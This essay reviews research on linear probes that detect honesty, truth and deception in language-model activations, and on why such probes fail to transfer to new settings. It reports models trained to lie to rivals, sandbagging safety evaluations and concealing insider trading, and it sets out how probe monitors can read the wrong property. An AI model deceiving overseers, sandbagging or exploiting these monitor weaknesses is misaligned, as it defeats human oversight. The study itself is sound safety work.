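# Testing concept probes on new data: what it shows about whether the concept is real inside a model

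## What is a concept probe, and what does it mean to call its concept real?

A concept probe is a small classifier that detects a named property, such as honesty or harmful intent, from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Safety researchers want probes because a model's written output can mislead. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that even a model's written step-by-step reasoning does not always match its internal reasoning. A probe uses the model's internal numbers instead of its written output, and it needs far less computation than a second model that monitors the first.

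Suppose an auditor fits an honesty probe on short factual answers, some honest and some not, and it sorts new answers of the same kind almost perfectly. A company now wants to use the model as a coding agent that reports on its own work, including which tests it ran, which ones failed, and what it left undone. Nobody has a labelled set of honest and dishonest reports to test the probe on, so the auditor has to decide whether to trust it there without that evidence. If the probe has found the model's own honesty variable, perhaps it will work wherever the model relies on that variable. Or perhaps the auditor has only learned that the probe works on short factual answers. Deciding between these depends partly on what it means for a probe to have "found" a variable.

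### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of computations called layers, each of which adds information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and in real models it has thousands of entries.

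A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·a + b

Here a is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along that direction raises the score, while moving it at right angles to that direction does not change it. A probe this simple can work only if models store properties in a suitably simple way. The idea that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces part of the evidence to Alain and Bengio, who found in 2016 that features such as the presence of a cat or dog were easier to extract from the deeper layers of vision models.

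There are two common ways to choose w. The difference-of-means method averages the activations of the positive examples and those of the negative examples, then subtracts the second average from the first, giving w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and finds the w and b that make the actual labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

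A toy example illustrates both. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, so each statement is a point on a plane. Our example uses four statements in such a model. The auditor is looking for dishonesty, so the dishonest statements are the positive examples.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Difference of means: 3a₁ + a₂ − 9 | Logistic regression: a₁ + a₂ − 4 |
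|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | honest | (0, 2) | −7 | −2 |
| Water freezes at 0 °C | honest | (2, 0) | −3 | −2 |
| Paris is in Peru | dishonest | (3, 3) | +3 | +2 |
| Water freezes at 50 °C | dishonest | (5, 1) | +7 | +2 |

The dishonest pair averages to (4, 2) and the honest pair to (1, 1), so the difference of means is w = (3, 1), and b = −9 puts zero halfway between the two averages. As the penalty shrinks, the logistic regression direction approaches (1, 1), with the boundary where the two entries sum to 4 (the table leaves out a scale factor, which does not affect the ranking). Both probes classify all four statements correctly. But for a fifth statement with activation (1, 4), the difference-of-means probe gives −2, honest, while the logistic probe gives +1, dishonest, and the four labelled examples are not enough to determine which is right.

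Real fitting data are larger and more carefully built. Bajwa and Poesio present each of 306 true facts twice to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the model could still finish it truthfully or not. They fit the probe only on tokens from the unfinished fact, because the instruction reveals the label. They then choose a layer by cross-validation, fitting the probe on part of the training data and scoring it on the rest, in rotation. For deception, this selects layer 12. One way they combine tokens is to score each one and average the scores.

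### Measuring success on old and new data

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the examples backwards. In the toy case, both probes correctly order all four pairs of one dishonest and one honest statement, so each has an AUROC of 1. One reversed pair would lower it to 0.75.

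AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so it needs no threshold. An auditor who wants an alarm does need a threshold, and then the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative examples that the probe flags, matters. If an agent writes 100,000 honest reports and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, the auditor gets 1,000 false alarms. Even if the probe also flagged all of 100 dishonest reports, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

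The two measures can also diverge when the data change. Suppose a new task lowers the first entry of every activation in the table by 3. All the difference-of-means scores drop by 9, to −16, −12, −6 and −2. The ranking is still perfect and the AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of zero now detects no examples of the concept. Bajwa and Poesio give a related reason for reporting AUROC, that no single threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data.

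How familiar the test data are matters more here. Held-out data are examples that the researcher keeps back from fitting but draws from the same source, such as the fifth of the facts that Bajwa and Poesio reserve for testing. Good results on them show that the probe did not merely memorise the examples it was fitted on. A probe transfers if it succeeds, without refitting, on data from a different source or setting, often called "out of distribution" data. Bajwa and Poesio also test their deception probes on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a motive to lie. The AUROC of one of their logistic-regression probes falls from 1.000 on held-out facts to 0.722 on two other deception data sets pooled together.

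Whether a data set tests transfer depends on what the probe was fitted to. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses role-playing as its source and three other data sets as targets, so role-playing data doesn't test transfer there, though it could for a probe fitted to other data. A new data set may differ from the source only slightly, as when the same template is filled with sums instead of cities, or it may contain a different sort of lie. The auditor wants to rely on the probe for coding reports, so those are the target setting, and they may differ from every available test set.

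### Two answers about what a probe reads

Is there something in the model that the probe is right or wrong about?

Feature realism is the view that a successful probe can pick out a variable that exists in the model whether or not anyone fits a probe to it. Instrumentalists treat the probe as a predictive tool, and think we can accept that it predicts well without believing that such a variable exists.

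An instrumentalist can call a probe wrong when its score disagrees with the label. A realist thinks the probe or the label can also be wrong about the model's own variable for the concept. Suppose a model has learned the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and outputs it in the same way as everything else it treats as true. A labeller sees a false statement and marks it dishonest, while the probe scores it as honest. The probe is wrong according to the label, but if the model does have its own variable for honesty, the probe read it correctly and the labeller made the mistake. An instrumentalist could also side with the probe, but only because its score helps predict something else, for instance that the model will repeat the claim when a user asks it to check.

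Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the same contrast under other names. They call an explanation ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there, and instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as prediction or control. In their view, when researchers report a "deception feature", much of the field implies that they have discovered something the model represents, but demonstrates only that they have built a useful fiction. They link instrumental adequacy to constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims to get observable outcomes right and that one can accept a theory without believing what it says about the unobservable.

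The parallel with electrons is imperfect, though. Electrons are hard to observe, but researchers can see and change every number inside a language model, including its activations, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress. The dispute is about whether some pattern in those numbers should count as a variable of the model or only as a convenient summary that a researcher has imposed.

One can be a realist about a feature without believing that a network has exactly one correct list of features. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical network that sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. One could account for its behaviour on twenty pictures with two variables (colour and shape), four (one per type of object) or even twenty (one per picture). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg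 and colleagues (2025) question the search for one true decomposition on similar grounds. They point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without deciding that only one of these levels is real. A realist about honesty can accept this and still hold that honesty is a variable in some good description of the model, and that this description would be just as good if nobody had fitted a probe.

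### Three claims that "real" can cover

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams and colleagues note that it sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Calling a direction "the honesty feature" claims a connection between the two, which can be a stronger or weaker claim.

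In the weakest sense, calling honesty real means that a classifier can recover its label from the activations better than chance. Held-out data test this directly, though researchers disagree about how to describe a good result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes held-out performance as a measure of how well the activations encode a property. Joshi and colleagues reject that step. In their example, a linear probe reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy on held-out data. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there, because the information may be present without the model using it in its own computation. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) takes a middle position, that a good probe suggests the activations are informative about a property and that later computations could therefore use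 it.

A stronger claim is that one variable carries the concept across settings. Herrmann and Levinstein call this uniformity, one of their four conditions for saying that a model has something like beliefs (the others are accuracy, coherence and use). The same way of decoding truth should work for the locations of cities and for the relative sizes of numbers. In one of their examples, a model stores truth along a single dimension, but the sign flips with the subject, so that high means true for cities and false for numbers. They count this as two ways of decoding, so the model fails uniformity even though truth can be decoded within each subject. A separate probe for each subject could reach an AUROC of 1, but the cities probe would score 0 on numbers.

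A further claim is that the model uses the variable, meaning that its value helps determine what the model does next. For Herrmann and Levinstein, an internal representation of truth has to be a tag that the model uses to compute its output. To establish such use, a researcher has to change something and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because observing activations is not enough, however many data sets are tested. One way to do this is steering, which means shifting activations along a direction during the computation.

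None of these claims guarantees the next. A variable might track dishonesty in every setting tested without affecting the model's output. A model might also use an honesty variable when it plays a character but a different mechanism when it reports on code. The auditor's hope depends mainly on the claim about one variable across settings, but the near-perfect score on held-out answers is mainly evidence that the concept can be decoded.

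### Smith's doubt about features

In 2024, many interpretability researchers were fairly confident, before testing, that a concept like honesty has its own variable inside a model. This was partly because of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a long list of directions without using any labels. Many of the directions they found looked strikingly meaningful. Lewis Smith (2024) questioned the view behind this work in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith worked on sparse autoencoders and was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but wrote in a personal capacity.

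The essay separates hypotheses that people often treated as one. The weak linear representation hypothesis holds that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions. The strong version extends this to all or the vast majority of features. A further assumption, monosemanticity, is that each direction stands for one thing that a human can understand in isolation. If both the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the model. Safety plans relied on this hope, proposing to list every feature and then check whether any of them was dangerous.

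Smith accepted the weak hypothesis and doubted the rest. It is unclear what counts as a single concept ("dog" could be one concept or a compound of all the breeds). Some internal variables may have no meaning outside the computation they belong to, like a counter for how many times a program has repeated a loop. The objection that matters most for an honesty probe comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through its complex dispositions to behave, without storing it anywhere as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search through possible continuations found that it led to better positions, but no part of the system short of the whole needs to contain a state that represents this reason. Smith asks whether goals and deception could be like this. If so, a model could deceive people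 systematically and still contain no deception variable for a probe to find.

In a later LessWrong review of the essay, Smith thought it had been too cautious, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong would have been a better title". Smith adds that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept, which leads to a regress. Smith also observes that "SAE realism" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder) has become much less common, and that researchers now value sparse autoencoders more for exploration and debugging than for finding a model's "ground truth" variables.

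Some readers objected to the statement that the weak hypothesis has considerable support. Smith replied in a comment that he meant one can often find uncontroversial examples of a network representing something with a direction, and he conceded that it is a bit of a leap from there to "some or many features". He also said that a structure would count against the strong hypothesis if it clearly did some job in the network's algorithm and did not fit the model of separate directions.

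The points above concern features in general, but an auditor has one particular probe. Discussing a later paper he co-wrote on deception detectors, Smith said he was not sure that a supervised probe for a specific bad behaviour requires solving what he calls the correspondence problem, which is roughly whether a state like the intention to deceive matches any identifiable structure inside the model. But someone must still decide which examples to label as lies. Smith noted that this decision normally rests on behaviour, whereas lying requires believing something, and behaviour alone may not settle what a model believes.

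## Why can a perfect score leave open what a probe measures?

Even if every label in the fitting data is correct, the labels may match several properties equally well. In the toy example, the dishonest statements were also false, surprising and unlikely to appear in a textbook, so a probe that detected any of these properties would have sorted all four statements correctly. Two properties are aliased when they have the same labels on all the fitting data. More data of the same kind won't separate them, because their labels will still match.

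### Control tasks

Researchers first had a slightly different worry, that a probe might learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. If the activations identify the word, a flexible enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they created a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is given one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag wherever it occurs. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

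A linear probe was right on 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network did only a tenth of a point better on the real tags, and could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

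*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* agreed that probes need controls but objected to this design. In the control task, "love" always has the same random tag, although in real language it can be a noun or a verb. The task is therefore little like real language, and the best model for it only memorises each word's tag.

The method is still used in adapted forms. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by reading only position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes beat these controls by about 0.28 in AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so they read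 something besides position.

That control works because somebody thought of position beforehand. Random labels are a good check for memorisation, but if the activations encode two properties and the labels fit both, a probe can be highly selective and still measure the wrong one.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found what looks like a case of this. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had fitted probes to separate true from false statements on several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. Azaria and Mitchell then tested the probes on a topic left out of the fitting, to check that they had found truth in general. In the reconstruction, probes fitted on other topics classified 82.6 per cent of statements about scientific facts correctly from the final layer of the model LLaMA 30b.

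Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts fell to 40.8 per cent at the final layer and 37.3 per cent at two slightly earlier layers, where guessing would give about 50. They refitted the probes on more data, including the affirmative versions of the facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, and accuracy rose to between 52.6 and 60.1 per cent.

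Scores below chance are a clue to what the probes measured. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated statement as false, and since about half of them are false, it would be right about half the time. A probe for whether the sentence would be true without its "not" would get every negated statement wrong. The observed 37 to 41 per cent lies between these, roughly as expected from a probe that partly ignores the "not".

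A probe trained without labels can also measure something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, fits a probe to pairs made of a statement and its negation, requiring only that the two probabilities sum to about 1 and that the probe be confident. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the final-layer probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, but its accuracy was only 55.2 per cent, so it was detecting negation rather than truth. They also point out that requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 could never single out truth, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is "true and P" and the probability that it isn't also sum to 1.

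Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a fix in 2024. As Jayabahu (2026) summarises their diagnosis in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that is sensitive to polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated).

A little arithmetic shows how such a mixture can go unnoticed. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations carry both t and the product t·p, and the probe's score is

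score = t + c·t·p = t(1 + c·p)

On affirmative statements, the score is t(1 + c), which ranks them perfectly for any positive c. On negated statements, it is t(1 − c), which ranks them correctly if c is below 1 but in reverse if c is above 1. Because t and t·p are equal on affirmative statements, those statements can't show whether the labels match t or t·p, so they can't determine what c should be. Adding negated statements can, because t and t·p differ on them.

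*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting method. The researcher subtracts the average activation and fits a truth direction to the truth labels by least squares, using affirmative and negated statements together. The researcher then finds a polarity direction by logistic regression on the labels "affirmative" and "negated". Projecting an activation onto the two directions gives two numbers, which a final classifier turns into a probability that the statement is true.

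The repair deals with negation, but other differences can still cause problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe fitted on both affirmative and negated statements, but without chat formatting, can perform poorly when the statements appear in a chat. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to evaluate correctness changes how well a probe generalises.

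### A game with an ally and a rival

For an auditor, a more worrying possibility is that a truth probe detects the answer the model is supposed to give, rather than the true answer. The two are the same when a researcher fits the probe on cases where the model behaves well. Jayabahu built a game to separate them.

A system prompt states a secret flag, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for its value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the prompt explains which letter stands for which value. Take a trial in which the flag is 1, L means 0 and K means 1:

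| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Token | whether the letter called for comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |

The letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial, so token differs from truth on many ally trials and the fit can separate them. Truth and action never differ on ally trials, because the game calls for telling the truth. A truth probe and an action probe fitted on ally trials with the same algorithm would therefore have the same training data and end up with the same weights.

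On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, and an exact relation follows. Switching from truth to action turns every positive into a negative and every negative into a positive. Every pair that AUROC counts as correctly ordered for truth is therefore in the wrong order for action, and a tie counts as half either way. So

AUROC for action = 1 − AUROC for truth

Four rival trials might have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and truth bits of 0, 1, 0 and 1. For truth, the positives then score 0.6 and 0.2, and the negatives score 0.9 and 0.4. Only one of the four positive-negative pairs is in the right order (0.6 above 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.25. For action, the bits are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the other three pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

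A truth probe can score far below chance on a deceptive model because it was tracking the prescribed answer all along. Such a score alone therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. Jayabahu cites two published cases of deception probes with below-chance AUROCs, 0.376 and 0.374, but does not claim that aliasing caused either.

### What happened when the labels came apart

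Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 42 layers, by rewarding it for playing the game well. After training, it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Because the model always lied on those trials, the probe's AUROC for action was 0.994. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, using truth labels, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. The flag's value could therefore still be read from the activations, even though the usual kind of truth probe ranked it almost perfectly backwards.

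The aliased labels did not force the ally-fitted probe to read the prescribed answer. When fitted at earlier layers of the same model, it ranked rival trials correctly. In one run it still did so at layer 16, but its AUROC was 0.008 at layer 27. Results for Llama-3.1-8B also varied between training runs. The final-layer AUROC was 0.056 in a run where the model learned to lie to rivals reliably, and 0.815 in another where it learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was. Neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted the probe's score across all the models tested.

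The mixed probe had 700 fitting examples and the ally-fitted one had about 350. Without a comparison at equal size, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels rather than from the extra examples. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which an auditor may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

A bigger problem is that the prompt states the flag, so the perfect score may mean only that the last layer still holds a copy of the digit. Consistent with this, adding the mixed-fit direction to this model's activations made almost none of its lies truthful. In another version, the model has to work out the flag. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, that queue Q holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. When Gemma was instructed to deceive rivals in this version, the mixed probe stayed at chance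 through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated flag was readable by layer 4. That delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied on only about 55 per cent of rival trials and answered only 73 per cent of ally trials correctly, and three attempts to train reliable deception on the inferred flag failed.

The queues also provide an example of aliasing unrelated to deception. If the rule in the fitting data is always "more than", the flag coincides with whether the first quantity is larger. A probe fitted on such data scored 1.000 at layers 16 and 20 on new trials with the same rule, and 0.000 when the rule was reversed.

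### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare how a model represents something under different prompts or at different stages of training. They can fit a new probe for each condition or use one frozen probe throughout, and the choice can matter a great deal.

Jayabahu wrote fifteen versions of the instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. With a new probe fitted on the ally trials for each version, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on one reference version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The model and activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from the probes,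 and the low score doesn't show that the wording removed information about truth from the activations.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Freezing tests whether one decoder keeps working, while refitting tests whether any linear decoder can be found. The score of a mixed-fit probe from the game with a stated flag fell as low as 0.282 on the version with an inferred flag. A probe refitted on the inferred flag scored 1.000, so the information was present but the old direction no longer decoded it.

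### Labels taken from instructions

Many deception probes, including Bajwa and Poesio's, take their labels from the instruction the model received. Being told to deceive and actually deceiving are different properties, and how far they are aliased depends on how obedient the model is. Jayabahu gives a formula for the rate at which they agree, when each question appears equally often under both instructions and the deceptive one really does ask for a lie:

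agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d]

Here h is the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d is the share under the deceptive one. In the flag game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8 per cent of these trials when told to be honest and 68.8 per cent when told to deceive, so the instruction label matched the lie label on about 78.5 per cent. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its labels always matched and its data could not show whether a probe was detecting the instruction or the lie.

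A probe fitted on the instruction labels can be tested on only the cases where the instruction called for a lie, to see whether it scores actual lies higher than refusals to lie. In two such tests on Gemma, each with a different wording of the instructions held out, the final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. A probe can therefore detect the instruction well without reliably indicating whether the model lied. The two probes were fitted and tested on different data, so the results don't show that one direction changed its meaning. The test can't be run on some models, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which lied on all 1,490 trials where it was told to, leaving no refusals to compare.

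In Bajwa and Poesio's design, the probe reads a true fact before the model has completed it, so false text can't explain a good score. The probe could still be detecting either that the model was told to deceive or that it is about to deceive.

### Knowledge and output in "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already noticed that a probe fitted in truthful contexts may detect either the correct answer or what the model will output. They trained eight models on each of twelve data sets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". In an addition task, the model with Bob in the prompt was supposed to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's examples where his answer differed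 from the correct one. An AUROC of 1 meant that the probe followed the correct answer, and 0 meant that it followed Bob's.

In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the correct answer. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output, much as in the flag game. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers fitted probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79. For comparison, probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method therefore got about three quarters of the way from that floor to that ceiling.

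This is encouraging for a realist, because the labels fit two readings and probes in the middle layers mostly learned the one that researchers wanted. Mallen and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a layer without any of Bob's examples. They measure each layer's margin above chance on familiar data and take the earliest layer with at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin. The rule assumes that a model computes what is true before it decides what to output. It mostly worked in these models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers on cue.

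### Correctness and the model's own judgement

Even when nobody tells a model to lie, a probe for correct answers may instead be detecting whether the model believes its answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu took one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept only the questions on which the model gave a confident verdict for both answers. In Lu's illustration, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then endorses this answer with a probability of 0.86.

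There are four kinds of answer:

- A: correct, and the model endorses it
- B: correct, and the model rejects it
- C: wrong, and the model endorses it
- D: wrong, and the model rejects it

Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so most of what a probe learns from is the contrast between A and D. Writing each letter for the average activation of its group, that contrast splits exactly into two parts:

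A − D = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)] + ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

The first bracket compares correct answers with wrong ones while holding the model's verdict fixed, and the second compares endorsed answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed. Finding out which part dominates requires comparing B and C, because a correctness probe should score B higher and a self-judgement probe should score C higher.

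Lu fitted ordinary difference-of-means probes using only the correctness labels, then tested the mathematics probes on films and the film probes on mathematics. In all eight tests, the probes ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874. When Lu separated the self-judgement and correctness parts, the self-judgement part scored above chance on the other domain every time (0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness part scored below chance every time (0.167 to 0.441). The difference remained after Lu adjusted for the length of the answers and the probability the model assigned to them.

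These cases were deliberately chosen to be unusual, from questions that the model only sometimes gets right, and they are weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. A more complex probe, or one fitted to the particular task, might also detect correctness where a probe based on a difference of averages does not. Still, these probes tracked the model's opinion even though the labels were for correctness, and they did so even in a domain they were not trained on.

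How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to find out. If a model reports 197 and believes that figure is correct, it has made a mistake but hasn't lied. The model's own judgement may therefore be the better thing to read for catching lies, but it is the wrong thing to read for finding out whether a piece of code really passed its tests.

### Which tests separate which properties

Suppose an auditor fits a probe in a context where the model answers truthfully, and the probe perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements. The table shows what the probe's AUROC for truth would be in four new settings, depending on which property it measures. The values assume that the probe measures that property perfectly, that the model knows the relevant facts in the first three settings, and that the model lies whenever a rival asks and otherwise gives the answer it judges to be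 true.

| Property the probe reads | New topic | Negated statements | Rival asks | Truths the model rejects, falsehoods it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth of the sentence without its "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task calls for | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer the model will give | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's own judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Testing on a new topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did, separates none of these properties. The other three settings together separate all five, but any two of them leave at least one pair indistinguishable. With a rival and negated statements, for example, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the probe reads truth or the model's own judgement. Real probes are less clear-cut, since they can read a mixture of properties and score between 0 and 1.

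The list of properties could go on, which is one form of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Sometimes another column would help. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a truth probe might measure "true and commonly believed", and an auditor could test for that with well-established facts that most people get wrong. They also suggest "true and verifiable". No labelled test could separate that property from truth, because nobody can label a statement that nobody can verify. A coding agent's report on work too large for anyone to check may contain many such statements.

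## How well do honesty and deception probes carry over to new settings?

### A strong result on a large model

The best-known evidence that deception probes transfer comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues fitted linear probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on two kinds of data. One used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, much like Bajwa and Poesio's. The other came from simple role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

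The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic situations. In one, the model acts as a trader and conceals that it used inside information. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which is called sandbagging. The AUROCs on the test sets were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers. They still thought the probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

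Apollo Research's short summary of its own work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), describes several failures. The probe sometimes flagged the model's honest confessions of earlier deception. An answer's average score was sometimes wrong even though its token scores looked reasonable, and some honest answers scored high for no obvious reason. Ordinary chat scored much lower than text from the deception scenarios, so the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. This could be a problem for our auditor. A coding agent that writes "I said the tests had passed, but two of them failed" is being honest, but the probe might flag it, and a false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

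When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the method in *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code didn't set the threshold as the original paper described. The code should have averaged the token scores within each chat answer and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of these averages exceeded it. Instead, it pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Correcting this error reduced the share of deceptive role-playing answers caught from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

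### The same data on smaller models

A 2026 replication applied the method to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, three Llama models and two Gemma models. For each model, one probe was fitted on each of the original study's three data sets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) and then tested on the other two. On held-out examples from the data set used for fitting, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests across data sets, the average was 0.468.

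Many of the probes did not perform at chance, even though their average was close to it. Only 11 of the 30 AUROCs were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged 0.41 or less to bring the overall average that low. The worst probes were those fitted on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, which had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models. Reversing their scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but an auditor would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

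A surface cue may be partly responsible. The role-playing data are free dialogue, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes fitted on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a fairly superficial feature separates the two classes in that data.

The replication doesn't refute the original result, because the two studies differ in more than model size. The small models only processed answers that the 70B model had written, so an answer labelled deceptive may not involve any deception by the small model. The replication also left out the probe fitted on contrasting instructions. It read activations 27.5 per cent of the way through each model, to match layer 22 of 80 in the original, but a small model may not perform the same computations at that depth.

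The choice of layer could matter a great deal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a role-playing probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while the replication got 0.157 with the same model. The probe also scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test. It read layer 15 of 32, whereas the replication read around the ninth layer. Other fitting details may also differ, so the layer may not explain the whole gap. The researchers chose layer 15 because an earlier analysis had found the best transfer there. An auditor can choose a layer the same way, but has to assume that the layer that transfers best between known data sets is also best for the target setting.

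### How much depends on the instructions

When researchers fit a probe on contrasting instructions, they have to choose the wording. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the wording matters by fitting 2,000 probes to Gemma-2-9B. They varied the instruction pair, the facts that the model processed, the layer, and the tokens whose activations they averaged. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7 per cent, the facts 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent.

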